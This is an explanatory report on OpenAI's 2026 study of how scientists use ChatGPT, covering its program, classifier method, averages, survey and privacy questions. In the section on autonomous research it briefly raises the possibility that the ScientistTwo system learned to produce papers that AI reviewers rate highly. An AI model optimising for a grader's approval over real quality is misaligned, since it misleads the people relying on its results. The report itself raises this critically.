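# "Science at the Frontier": OpenAI's 2026 study of how scientists use ChatGPT

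## What is "Science at the Frontier", and who wrote it?

*Science at the Frontier*, by Chris Liao, Carl Shan and Aaron Chatterji, is a study of how academic scientists use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. It draws on 580,186 messages that 1,819 scientists sent while they had free access to OpenAI's models, and on a much smaller survey. The paper is dated November 6, 2026. On November 16, OpenAI published a summary page, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, with links to the full report and a shorter document of key takeaways.

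All three authors have ties to OpenAI. Shan works there, Chatterji lists both Duke University and OpenAI, and Liao lists the University of California, Berkeley and OpenAI. A footnote on the title page says Liao is a paid contractor at the company. 许 (2026), summarizing the journal *Nature*'s coverage for Chinese readers in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, introduced Liao only as a co-author from Berkeley, so anyone who read just that article would take Liao for an outside academic. 许 did note that the paper has not gone through peer review, the check by independent specialists that journals require before publication. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), in *科学家拿AI干什么？*, attributes the work to OpenAI's economic research team.

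News reports often confuse the 1,819 scientists whose messages OpenAI analyzed with the people who answered its survey. Only 251 people took the survey, and 250 of them answered its question about the pace of discovery, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) made clear. A headline saying that 98% of scientists expect AI to speed up discovery therefore refers to 98% of those 250 people. 智东西 made the reverse mistake when it attributed to "surveyed scientists" the finding that 68% had used ChatGPT to work on research ideas, which is a count from the messages. OpenAI's own wording makes the two groups easy to confuse. The line under the title of its summary page goes from how more than 1,800 scientists used ChatGPT straight to "what they expect AI to mean for scientific discovery", and the paper's abstract gives the number of scientists in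 the message data but not the number in the survey.

Liao and colleagues draw three of their four main findings from the messages. They used an automatic classifier to judge which messages were part of scientific work, and reading and writing make up over half of these for the average scientist. Scientists exploring a research direction often ask the AI to propose what to investigate. But once they are developing a specific question, they typically supply the question or idea themselves and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it. They follow up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request requires more expertise. The fourth finding comes from the survey, in which 98% of respondents expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. The reason they give most often is that research tasks get done faster.

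### The program behind the data

The scientists in the study all belonged to ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, a program that gives approved academics free access to OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI opened the program on July 29, 2026, announcing it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). It aimed to reach 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. A few institutions already had access at launch, including the Institute for Advanced Study and France's École normale supérieure. Each participant got a year of service roughly equal to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026).

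Applicants had to belong to a degree-granting college or university with a high level of research activity, verify their affiliation, and describe their research and how they planned to use the tools. According to the University of Oklahoma's letter to faculty, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), only faculty and postdoctoral researchers in eligible scientific fields could apply, and each needed a paper posted within the past three years on one of three preprint servers, which are websites where scientists share papers before journal review. Successful applicants could each invite up to four students or collaborators from the same institution, who did not have to meet the publication requirement themselves.

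Demand exceeded the available places in under two weeks. By August 10, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications from teams of up to five, representing up to 65,000 people. It put new applicants on a waitlist and announced a lottery among eligible applicants for the first 10,000 seats. If every winning team filled its five seats, 2,000 teams would get in, fewer than one in six of those that had applied.

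Participants received three tools. ChatGPT is a chatbot, which uses a language model to reply to questions or documents that a user enters. Codex is an agent for programming. An agent carries out a series of steps on its own, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors, before returning a result. ChatGPT Work is an agent for office tasks. Reuters (2026) reported its release on July 9, less than three weeks before the program opened, and said it uses context from a user's apps and files to produce finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. SiliconANGLE gave the example of a user who submits a batch of customer support requests and gets back a slide with a chart of the main points.

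In OpenAI's rough division, scientists would use ChatGPT to question ideas, acquire knowledge, generate hypotheses and communicate results. They would use Codex to write and debug code, analyze datasets and build reproducible workflows, and ChatGPT Work for longer projects such as a grant application, a literature review or a manuscript draft. The study included messages from all three products, 智东西 reported, so its figures for "ChatGPT" cover much more than chatbot conversations.

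At launch the tools ran on the GPT-5.6 family of models: Luna for quick, light tasks, Terra for everyday research and Sol for the hardest problems. Sol scored 83% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 98% on the same tier, according to OpenAI's product page for scientists. The messages in the study date from August 20 to September 22, 2026, and the tools have changed since.

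The program is part of OpenAI's commitment of more than $250 million through 2027 to support scientific research outside the company. The commitment also includes NextGenAI, a $50 million initiative for research institutions, and OpenAI's work with the US Department of Energy on the Genesis Mission, which is meant to bring frontier AI to researchers at national laboratories and universities. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a separate figure for the free accounts. A year of Pro for 100,000 people would cost $240 million at list price, nearly the whole sum, but OpenAI's own cost of providing the service may be different.

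On November 16, the day the study appeared, OpenAI announced that it would expand the program. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the target to 200,000 researchers. (The older figure of 100,000 still turns up, for example in 许's article of December 3.) By then 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, about eleven times as many as the study covers. The terms of the new round differ from the first in almost every respect, as the announcement, the program's current help page and EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) set them out:

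| | First round | New round |
|---|---|---|
| Applications opened | July 29, 2026 | November 23, 2026 |
| Selection | Lottery among eligible applicants | First come, first served |
| Seats per award | Up to five | Up to three |
| Plan | ChatGPT Pro | ChatGPT Plus, a lower tier |
| Collaborators | Same institution only | Same or another academic institution |
| Size | 10,000 seats in the initial cohort | 50,000 grants, for up to 150,000 people |

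OpenAI dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers. It said it moved from Pro to Plus because most participants' usage in the pilot would have fitted within the Plus limits. Most of the scientists the study describes as "at the frontier" therefore did not need the top plan's allowance. Eligibility now covers seven fields, from biology to physics, the same seven that Liao and colleagues compare. The eligibility rules and the study both leave out social scientists and humanities scholars.

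### Earlier usage reports, and OpenAI's interest in this one

In September 2025, OpenAI published *How people are using ChatGPT*, which dealt with consumers in general. The direct forerunner of the new study is OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator*, published in January 2026. For that report, OpenAI analyzed a random sample of anonymized ChatGPT conversations from 2025 and picked out those on "advanced" topics in science and mathematics, which it defined as research-oriented and requiring graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer well. These messages grew about 47% over the year, from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million a week, and nearly 1.3 million people a week were sending them. OpenAI repeated the 1.3 million and 8.4 million figures in its July announcement of the program.

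The January numbers are far larger than those in the November study, but they are less informative about scientists. They count people by what they discussed, without checking whether someone was a doctoral student, an industrial engineer or a professor. The November study starts from people whom OpenAI had admitted to a program for academics. The January users averaged between six and seven advanced messages a week, while the 1,819 scientists in the November study averaged about 319 scientific messages over 34 days, or roughly 66 a week. This tenfold gap is only a rough guide, because the two reports define their messages differently and a few very heavy users can raise an average like this. Still, it suggests that people in the program use these tools much more heavily than the broad public that discusses science with ChatGPT.

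The January report was also advocacy. It closed with policy suggestions, and Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reported that OpenAI was urging policymakers to expand AI training and to open up data and access to frontier AI. The day before the November study came out, OpenAI started a science blog with the post *Our new blog for science*. Its announcement of the expanded program used a survey result to help promote a product, citing participants' estimate that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI.

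OpenAI has a commercial interest in the study, because evidence that scientists use ChatGPT for serious work, save time with it and expect discoveries from it helps the company sell it. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals and, since 2024, has sold ChatGPT Edu to universities. It also offers research organizations a specialized life-science model, GPT-Rosalind. SiliconANGLE judged that the free program could help OpenAI's revenue in higher education. The free seats run for up to a year, and a laboratory that has rebuilt its routines around the tools by then is a likely customer.

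OpenAI's commercial interest does not make the message counts wrong, and Liao and colleagues did publish unfavorable results, such as the finding that 45% of respondents named the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty. The interest matters more for the figures that depend on participants' own judgment, because OpenAI both gave them free subscriptions and asked the questions. It also matters for the choice of which figures to put at the top of a web page.

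In return, OpenAI offers a record of behavior that outsiders cannot get. Studies of AI in science usually rely on asking researchers or looking for traces of AI in what they publish, and both methods miss a lot. According to 许, the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann of the University of Copenhagen told *Nature* that most journals allow authors to use AI if they declare it, but few declare it. Porsdam Mann sees a huge gap between how widely scientists use AI in writing and how often they acknowledge it. Message records do not depend on scientists' willingness to disclose their AI use. They also show what a scientist asked for next, which few people could remember a month later.

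However, nobody outside OpenAI can check the figures against the original conversations. OpenAI states on the program's help page, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, that it may study how participants use ChatGPT and may combine their data with publicly available data, but will publish findings only in aggregate, de-identified form. Its better-known promise not to train models on participants' data by default does not rule out this kind of research. The authors worked from category labels and did not read the messages. Only other companies that run such services have comparable records. The closest parallel is Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions with the rival model Claude, published on November 5. It is also a company's study of its own product.

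## How did the authors turn private chats into data?

Liao and colleagues used an AI model, the classifier, to label the messages that scientists in OpenAI's free program sent between August 20 and September 22, 2026, and then counted the labels. The labels recorded whether each message was part of scientific work and, if so, what kind.

### The sample and its categories

Each scientist sent an average of about 319 scientific messages over those 34 days, or roughly nine a day (13 if they worked only on weekdays). Their total use was probably higher, because the count excludes messages the classifier judged unrelated to science.

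OpenAI announced its lottery for places in the program on August 10, so winners had held their free accounts for at most ten days when the count began. Many of them surely knew ChatGPT already, but some of the recorded use may be scientists trying out a new tool. The dates also cover the start of the academic year at many universities, when teaching takes up time. A month around a big grant deadline might have produced more writing.

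The scientists include research staff and faculty members, according to 许. Students could also join as invited team members. If every participant joined through a full team of five, the 1,819 scientists would represent only about 364 teams. Members of a team often share a subject, a programming language and working habits, so the sample is probably less varied than 1,819 researchers chosen separately would be.

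Research tasks differ between fields, so Liao and colleagues compare seven of them: mathematics, physics, engineering, computer science, biology, chemistry (including materials science), and Earth and planetary science. If the scientists were evenly split, each field would have about 260. The authors also compare three age groups (18–29, 30–39, and 40 and older) because experience and responsibilities may shape how people use AI. Age is a rough measure of both. A 32-year-old may be a postdoctoral researcher or run a laboratory, and the oldest group includes both newly tenured professors and those about to retire.

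The study also divides the data by scientific activity. The categories include reading and knowledge acquisition, writing and communication, developing research software, analyzing evidence and theory, ideation (exploring what to investigate and turning it into a research question) and research administration. The survey asked about eight activities. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) summarizes an earlier OpenAI analysis of June and July 2026 that used much the same names. That analysis reported ChatGPT and Codex separately. Reading made up more than 35% of ChatGPT requests, and software development made up nearly 30% of Codex usage. The new study combines the products, so its overall share for software depends partly on how many scientists use Codex and how often.

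Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) used different categories in *AI in Science*. They sorted 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's AI model, by a list of scientific tasks developed at MIT. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* reports that data analysis and modeling accounted for 42% of those interactions and research communication for 14%. In OpenAI's study, writing and communication alone accounted for 27%. The two companies have different users, and the studies also define their categories differently. A request to explain a statistical result in a paper could count as reading on one list and as data analysis on another.

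Google's researchers also had a harder time finding the scientific chats. Codreanu and colleagues started with the general public and needed three stages. A classifier removed educational chats and those unrelated to work. A filter then kept the occupations in which research is concentrated, and a second classifier picked out the science, because those occupations also include many people who aren't scientists. OpenAI had already verified that its applicants belonged to research universities, so Liao and colleagues mainly had to separate scientists' research from the rest of their lives. Some messages are still hard to classify, such as a professor's request for help with a lecture, a recommendation letter or a travel claim, which is work but may not be science. How the classifier treats these requests affects every percentage in OpenAI's study, because the authors calculate the percentages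 as shares of all scientific messages.

### Labels without messages

To protect the scientists' privacy, the authors worked only from the labels and did not read the messages or ChatGPT's replies, 智东西 reported. OpenAI usually does this in such studies. For *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) had ChatGPT label more than 800,000 work-related messages and never read them. They used AI-generated summaries of the messages to give readers an idea of what a category contained. For OpenAI's 2025 study of consumers, AI models labeled the messages after personal information was removed, according to *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, from the United Nations University (UNU).

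Besides topic, Liao and colleagues needed labels for who had supplied the idea in a conversation about ideas, whether a message asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its earlier output, and how much scientific expertise a request called for. These are harder to label than topic, because two specialists reading the same conversation could disagree on any of them. According to 智东西, about 6% of the messages on ideation fitted none of the categories for who supplied what.

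*Nature* reported the criticism, relayed by 许, that no person could verify the labels because a tool did the sorting and the team did not read the messages. The criticism is fair, but a team can test a classifier without opening private chats. It can ask volunteers to share some of their conversations, have scientists label these by hand, and publish how often the classifier agrees with them in each category. Liao and colleagues thank five people for help with the classifications. Even a good score on the volunteers' chats would leave some doubt about the private ones, which may be longer, more technical or in other languages, and no outsider can repeat the test on those.

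Occasional random errors by the classifier hardly affect the big categories, but in a small category they can outnumber the real cases. Requests for end-to-end autonomous research, where the AI carries out a whole project by itself, make up 0.4% of the average scientist's scientific messages, according to EconoTimes. If the classifier wrongly put one in 250 other messages into this category, the study would report 0.4% even if no scientist had made such a request.

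Counts of how many scientists use ChatGPT for a given task have a similar weakness. The authors counted a scientist as using it for research ideas only if that person had sent at least three messages on the subject, 智东西 reported. This threshold guards against one or two false labels, but it works better for light users than for heavy ones. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels one in 100 other messages as being about research ideas. A scientist who sends 30 messages will usually have no false labels. One who sends 319, the average in this study, can expect about three, and could be counted without ever having discussed a research idea. The true error rate may be far lower, but the example shows that the classifier must be very accurate for a count of people to be reliable.

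Consistent errors are more serious because a larger sample does not reduce them. A biologist might paste in a paper and ask whether its method would work on a different tissue, which is both reading and the start of a research idea. If the classifier always labels such messages as reading, it will understate ideation across all 580,186 messages. The boundary between the two categories deserves a careful check because reading is the largest category and ideation is central to the study's second finding.

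Classification errors could also create false differences between fields. Computer code is easy to recognize, but a request to explain a step in a mathematical proof is harder to classify because it could be learning, analysis or checking a manuscript. If the classifier makes more mistakes with mathematics than with computer science, mathematicians and computer scientists will appear to use ChatGPT differently even where they use it the same way. Language poses a similar problem, because OpenAI's program has members in 33 countries and UNU warned that the automatic classifiers in the 2025 study could go wrong on nuanced or multilingual conversations.

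Finally, many messages mean little by themselves. "Try the second option" could be about a grant application or a failed simulation, and a classifier can only identify the topic using the earlier part of the conversation.

The broad results are still credible, because only a very inaccurate classifier would show scientists using ChatGPT a great deal for reading and writing if they didn't. Small categories, narrow gaps between fields and the finer judgments about who supplied an idea call for more caution.

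### Averaging over scientists

Once every message has a label, there are two ways to calculate what share of them concerns, say, code. One is to put all the messages together and count. The other is to work out the share for each scientist and then average those shares. The results can be far apart, as an invented example with two scientists shows:

| | Scientific messages | Messages on code | Share on code |
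|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist A | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Scientist B | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All messages together | 1,050 | 810 | 77% |
| Average of the two scientists | | | 50% |

Scientist A sent 95% of the messages, so the combined figure of 77% almost entirely reflects A's messages. The average of 50% gives both scientists equal weight. Liao and colleagues use this scientist-level average for their main figures, including the share of each activity and how often scientists follow up on ChatGPT's output.

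It is the better choice for a study of how scientists work. Programming with an agent can produce long runs of short instructions, and a few hundred people who do this all day could otherwise dominate the results for all 1,819. The combined figure would be more useful for planning OpenAI's computing capacity, because it describes the load on the system.

Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing make up over half of the *average scientist's* messages. 许 instead wrote that more than half of the messages concerned these two activities. If the heaviest users mostly write code, reading and writing could account for less than half of the 580,186 messages, and the study's finding would still hold.

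Comparisons with other reports can mislead for the same reason. Chin and Richmond present some of their figures as shares of all messages, and note that this gives more weight to people who send more messages. In that comparison, they reduced the effect by including only the middle half of users by message volume. Comparing their percentages with the new study's means comparing two different kinds of average, as well as office workers with scientists.

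Equal weighting also has drawbacks. A scientist who sent four messages, one of them about code, enters the average as 25% code and counts as much as a colleague who sent a thousand, though four messages are weak evidence of anyone's habits. The average can also be far from every individual's share. In the example, neither scientist devotes close to half of their messages to code, and a study that reported only the 50% would miss that one of them is mainly a programmer and the other isn't.

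Whichever average the authors choose, they are counting messages, which don't measure how long a task takes. A scientist polishing an abstract may send ten messages in five minutes, each asking for a slightly different sentence. The same scientist may send Codex one instruction to write a program that takes it an hour. The abstract would then count ten times as much as the program. So a 27% share for writing and communication does not mean that scientists spend 27% of their time with ChatGPT on writing, let alone 27% of their working day.

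The message count is an even poorer measure of value. A question that exposes a flaw in an experiment before anyone runs it may save a laboratory months, but it counts the same as a request to fix a comma. Messages that produced nothing useful also count, and a poor answer can raise the total because the scientist may have to ask again. The figures show where scientists turn to ChatGPT for help, but OpenAI had to ask them whether the help was worthwhile.

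### The survey

The survey gathered information that the message labels could not provide. For each of the eight activities, respondents estimated how long the same work would take without AI, at the same quality. They also estimated how much sooner an important discovery in their field would come with AI. They reported difficulties they had had using ChatGPT and chose up to three main constraints on their research. They could answer some questions in their own words.

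According to EconoTimes, OpenAI carried out the survey during the summer pilot. The respondents had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then opted into a survey about AI, so EconoTimes cautioned that their answers may not reflect the views of scientists outside the program. 许 wrote that OpenAI questioned 251 "of them", which would make the respondents about 14% of the 1,819 scientists whose messages it analyzed. 智东西 and EconoTimes are less specific, calling the respondents only participants.

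Neither 许 nor EconoTimes reports how many people OpenAI invited. If it invited all 1,819 scientists, the 251 who answered were about one in seven. If it invited a full first cohort of 10,000, they were about one in 40. A lower response rate leaves more room for enthusiasts, or people with a complaint, to be overrepresented.

Even if the respondents were perfectly random, 251 answers would give a margin of error of about six percentage points on either side of a result near 50%. The margin grows when the authors split the answers by field. Seven equal groups would have about 36 respondents each, with a margin of about 16 points, so a ten-point gap between, for example, physicists and biologists could easily be due to chance.

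The number of answers also varies by question. Only 224 written answers explain why AI might speed up discovery, and OpenAI drew 367 separate reasons from them, according to 智东西. Of these reasons, 52% concern getting research tasks done faster. One person could give several reasons, so this figure can't be read directly as a share of respondents.

### What happens to an unpublished idea?

The most sensitive thing in a scientist's chat is often a result or a question that nobody else has yet. OpenAI does not train on the program's data by default, so an idea typed into ChatGPT should not resurface in a later model's answers. Many scientists still worry, and two disputes made the worry public in October 2026. Tom Howarth reported on both in *Science*, and Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) summarizes his article.

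The first case followed OpenAI's announcement that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked extensively with Levent Alpöge using Codex, asked whether that work could have contributed to the solution. OpenAI replied that it had investigated, and that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. The second case followed Anthropic's announcement of a newly identified enzyme system. The computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre, whose group had long worked on such systems, said that its members had given Claude their unpublished drafts. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts. Neither scientist claimed to have proof that a company had used their work.

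Howarth's article also raises a risk that a ban on training does not remove. A company that analyzes conversations in bulk could learn which problems are attracting attention, where researchers are stuck and which research seems close to a breakthrough, without copying anyone's manuscript. Small specialties are the most exposed, because a handful of people who keep discussing an unusual problem are easy to notice.

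*Science at the Frontier* analyzes conversations in bulk, but only in broad categories. A reader learns how often physicists ask for help with writing, but not what any physicist is writing. The risk would grow if a company sorted the same messages by research problem, and a scientist outside the company would have no easy way to find out. For especially sensitive work, Howarth's article suggests an open-weight model, which a laboratory can download and run on its own computers. OpenAI's data doesn't include ideas that scientists develop this way or keep out of chatbots entirely, and these may include some of the ideas they value most.

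## What do scientists ask ChatGPT to do?

Scientists mostly ask ChatGPT to help them read and write. According to EconoTimes, reading and knowledge acquisition account for 27.7% of the average scientist's scientific messages, and writing and communication for 26.9%. A scientist who sent the average 319 messages over the 34 days in these proportions would have sent two to three messages a day for each purpose. The difference between the two shares is too small to matter, since writing might have come out ahead if the classifier had treated a few borderline messages differently.

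The other 45% of messages cover software, analysis, ideation, administration and rarer uses. Each of these takes up less than writing does, since 智东西 lists reading and writing as the two most common activities. The requests in this table are invented, but each would fit its category:

| Scientific activity | Invented example of a request |
|---|---|
| Reading and knowledge acquisition | Explain where these four papers on battery electrolytes disagree |
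| Writing and communication | Cut this abstract to 200 words without losing the main result |
| Research software | Find out why my simulation crashes when I double the grid size |
| Analyzing evidence and theory | Tell me whether this statistical test suits a sample of 24 mice |
| Ideation | Suggest what could explain these two odd results, and what to investigate next |
| Research administration | Draw up a schedule for five students who share one microscope |

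OpenAI (2026), a January report on people who discuss advanced science with ChatGPT, listed similar uses: reading and synthesizing technical literature, writing and debugging code, analyzing data and planning experiments. According to Axios, the report found that scientists and engineers used ChatGPT most for writing and communication and least for analysis and calculation. The emphasis on text therefore predates the program, and free accounts can't fully explain it.

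Most scientists can use ChatGPT for an activity that makes up a small share of messages. For example, 68% of scientists used it for research ideas, but that figure includes anyone who sent three messages on the subject, which is less than 1% of the average scientist's total.

Zhicheng Lin, who studies how research works at Yonsei University in South Korea, was surprised that scientists used AI mainly to speed up research and to develop and broaden ideas, and less to make their reports better and their results more accurate. Lin also thought that they still made limited use of it for data and software. Both remarks come from البيان's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026), an Arabic summary of *Nature*'s coverage. (The summary describes the study as published in *Nature*, but the journal only reported on it, on November 30.)

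Lin's first remark is hard to test with these data because the categories describe the task but not its purpose. A scientist who asks for a clearer methods section may be saving time, improving the paper, or both. Whether the second remark holds depends on what you measure, because counting messages understates the work scientists hand over to Codex.

### How scientists divide work between ChatGPT and Codex

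OpenAI published separate figures for the two products only in its earlier analysis, which covers June 21 to July 20, 2026. In that period, software development made up nearly 30% of scientists' Codex usage, so most of what they did with the programming agent was something else. OpenAI says that Codex supports "research execution and formal analysis", which includes analyzing results as well as writing code. For example, a physicist may use Codex to fit a curve to a dataset because it can open the file and run the calculation, even if they have no interest in the code.

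OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 for software developers, but *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the number of users grew fastest among non-developers in the first half of 2026. Among OpenAI's own staff, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work. If academics make the same switch, they will do more of their reading and writing through agents. They might then send fewer messages while handing over more work, and a study that counts messages would show a decline in use.

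In its July announcement, OpenAI also estimated how long each request would have taken a person. Among scientists in the top 20% of AI usage in their field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks of four hours or more, compared with 3.5% among the rest. OpenAI concluded that the heaviest users take on "more ambitious work". That may be true, but the figures don't show whether the heavy use or the longer tasks came first. Scientists with many long tasks to delegate have good reason to use AI heavily, and those who use it heavily for other reasons may gradually trust it with longer tasks.

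In both groups, at least 93% of requests were for something a person could do in less than four hours. Johnston and colleagues found that among individual Codex users in general, the share who made at least one request for a task of more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. The two findings don't conflict, because one such request is enough for a person to count, even if all their other requests are small.

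The June–July and November percentages are too different in what they measure to show that scientists now read less with AI. The earlier figure for reading, more than 35%, covers only ChatGPT, while the 27.7% also covers Codex, and adding a programming agent would lower the share for reading even if nobody changed their habits. The earlier data also end before the program opened, whereas the November study describes scientists who had applied for free access and received it, with higher usage limits than many of them had before. The earlier figures are shares of requests, while the November ones are averages across scientists. The time of year differs too, and many academics do more research and less teaching in early summer than in September.

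### Research without the scientist

Requests for end-to-end autonomous research are rare, making up 0.4% of scientific messages. Someone who sent 319 messages would have made one or two such requests in the whole period. Delegating a large piece of a project is much more common. Even among OpenAI's lighter users in June and July, tasks of four hours or more had about nine times the 0.4% share, although the two samples are not strictly comparable.

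The 0.4% describes what these scientists asked for in August and September 2026, and is little evidence of what AI can do. Several research teams have built systems that carry out whole projects, at least in fields where the experiments run on a computer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which comes up with ideas, writes code, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, though the workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

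Pfister (2026) set a higher standard in *ScientistTwo*. The system starts from a problem that a human expert provides, forms and tests hypotheses, and produces a paper with working code. Pfister compared its results with papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. Its solutions consistently outperformed the best human-built models, and its papers received higher average ratings than human-written ones. The performance of its solutions is stronger evidence than the ratings, because AI reviewers gave those ratings. ScientistTwo puts its work through simulated peer review along the way, so it may have become good at producing papers that such reviewers rate highly.

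One reason scientists rarely ask ChatGPT to do a whole project is that most of the seven fields in OpenAI's study depend at least partly on physical work. A chemist can't ask ChatGPT to run a reaction from start to finish unless the laboratory has robots that it can control. Another reason is that AI research systems include more than a language model. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a controller, which ChatGPT users don't get, that manages several research agents in parallel and checks their work at each stage. Ha removed parts of the system to see what mattered and found that reliability depended on this coordination as well as on the underlying model.

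Scientists may also get better results by staying involved. Ha argues that fully autonomous agents explore too narrow a range of ideas and tend to pursue small, immediate improvements. Scientists can use Ha's system as a partner or let it work alone. An early version, used as a partner, helped produce a paper accepted at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. Some scientists also want to choose their own questions, or don't want to put their names on work they haven't followed.

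The 0.4% figure may be low partly because requests are counted individually. A scientist can hand over nearly a whole project in pieces, by asking for a literature summary on Monday, code on Tuesday and a draft on Friday. Each request is then counted as reading, software or writing, and none as autonomous research. The figure is good evidence that scientists in the program seldom gave up control of a project in a single step, but it doesn't measure how much of the work they did themselves.

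### Fields and generations

The averages combine fields with very different daily work. OpenAI's July announcement gives two examples. The physicist Rogerio Jorge and colleagues use AI to develop open-source software that laboratories and companies use to design fusion devices. Three theoretical computer scientists worked with GPT-5.5 Pro on a proof about how efficiently computers can solve certain geometry problems, then checked and improved it themselves. The work of Jorge's team would fall mostly under software, and the theorists' work mostly under analysis.

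OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report from July 2026, describes scientists using coding agents to modernize old research software. Many widely used tools in genomics and other data-rich fields began as code that a small academic team wrote for a paper, and they have not kept up with the growing volume of data. A biologist who maintains one of these tools may send more messages about code than a computer scientist who works on theory.

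Liao and colleagues compare scientists across seven fields and three age groups. Published papers provide evidence from outside OpenAI, at least about writing. *How scientists are using AI in 2026* (Margolis, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that put AI use in papers at 6.3% in mathematics and 17.5% in computer science. In *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) followed 71,133 authors from 2023 to September 2026 and found that mathematicians who started out avoiding AI prose tended to keep avoiding it.

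Chen and colleagues scored each author's abstracts for resemblance to AI-written text. They compared the share that looked AI-assisted with the share expected given the author's field, country, experience and other characteristics. In 2023–2024, 52.9% of authors had fewer such abstracts than expected, but by 2026 that had fallen to 37.2%. Of the authors who were below expectation at the start, more than half in mathematics and in physics and astronomy were still below it in both 2025 and 2026, compared with about a quarter or less in computer science, engineering and business.

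Chen and colleagues' results show whose writing resembles an AI's, but writing is only one use of AI. A mathematician could discuss proofs with ChatGPT every day and still write every abstract alone. OpenAI says that in the six months before July, AI went from occasional use on isolated problems to a more regular part of mathematical research. The results therefore give some reason to expect that the program's mathematicians devote a smaller share of their ChatGPT use to writing, but no reason to expect that they use it less overall.

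The evidence on age is more limited. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which signs of AI writing spread faster among early-career biomedical authors and were more common in teams with less publishing experience. That gives some reason to expect more writing help in OpenAI's youngest group, those aged 18–29. A higher share for writing among scientists over 40 could reflect their jobs more than their attitude to AI, because senior scientists have more to write, including grant applications, reports and recommendation letters, and usually write less code.

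### Do authors declare the help they get?

More than a quarter of messages are about writing and communication, so a good deal of text that ChatGPT has written or edited must end up in papers. As mentioned earlier, Sebastian Porsdam Mann complains that few authors declare this use, though most journals allow it if they do.

The best recent evidence, from computer science, is less bleak. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) collected 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences with rules on AI disclosure. It found statements in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, and in 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. These shares are far from "few", although some of the statements declare that the authors did *not* use AI. Computer scientists are also more open than most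 scientists to using AI and disclosing it, so the rates in biology or chemistry could be much lower.

Disclosure rules are patchy even in computer science. Of 65 top conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi examined, 35 had a disclosure policy. Many of these policies borrow from that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which permits AI-generated content but requires authors to disclose it fully, and advises them to disclose when in doubt. Two other large societies, AAAI and IEEE, ask authors to disclose any use but give little guidance on when or where. None of the major societies specifies which details a disclosure must include.

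Authors therefore have to decide for themselves which uses of AI to disclose, and they often disclose the ones that readers care about least. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always needed). Respondents thought disclosure most necessary when AI had generated synthetic data, helped develop a theory or proposed hypotheses, and rarely necessary when it had edited a paper for readability. They also wanted more disclosure where the human had done less. But the uses that authors disclosed most often were polishing text and editing code. Respondents also wanted authors to take explicit responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR statements did not do so.

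Some authors may not disclose their use of AI because they see no need to. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which some thought their own use was appropriate, or too normal to mention. Others may fear looking bad, and that fear has some basis. In an experiment Mohapatra and Pruthi also describe, readers gave abstracts written entirely by AI the lowest scores for quality and trust. But they rated human-written abstracts edited by AI the clearest, so an author who used ChatGPT only to fix the language may have little to lose by admitting it. Chen and colleagues disclose that they used GPT-6.1 to improve the language of parts of their manuscript and for some coding, and say that they checked the results.

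OpenAI's figures don't show how large the gap is, because writing and communication can include talks and emails as well as papers, and some journals may not require a declaration for light editing. Measuring undeclared use would require comparing what scientists asked ChatGPT to do for a particular paper with what the paper says about it. The message data do support the first half of Porsdam Mann's claim, that scientists use AI for writing on a large scale. How much the second half matters ethically depends on what they used it for, since an undeclared AI-generated hypothesis matters more to readers than an undeclared punctuation fix.

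### Are scientists letting AI referee papers?

许 reported that more than a quarter of the scientists used AI to evaluate manuscripts. That is at least 455 people. 许's article and the one in البيان both present this as evidence that scientists use AI for peer review. Elisabeth Bik, a scientific integrity consultant, told *Nature* that such use is somewhat worrying. She noted that many journals restrict or ban it.

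The worry is reasonable. A referee receives an unpublished manuscript in confidence, and pasting it into a chatbot shares it with a company without the authors' consent. OpenAI's promise not to train on the program's data by default reduces the harm, but the manuscript has still been disclosed. The journal also asked for the referee's own judgment. If several referees rely on the same model, an editor may receive reviews that look independent but miss the same problems.

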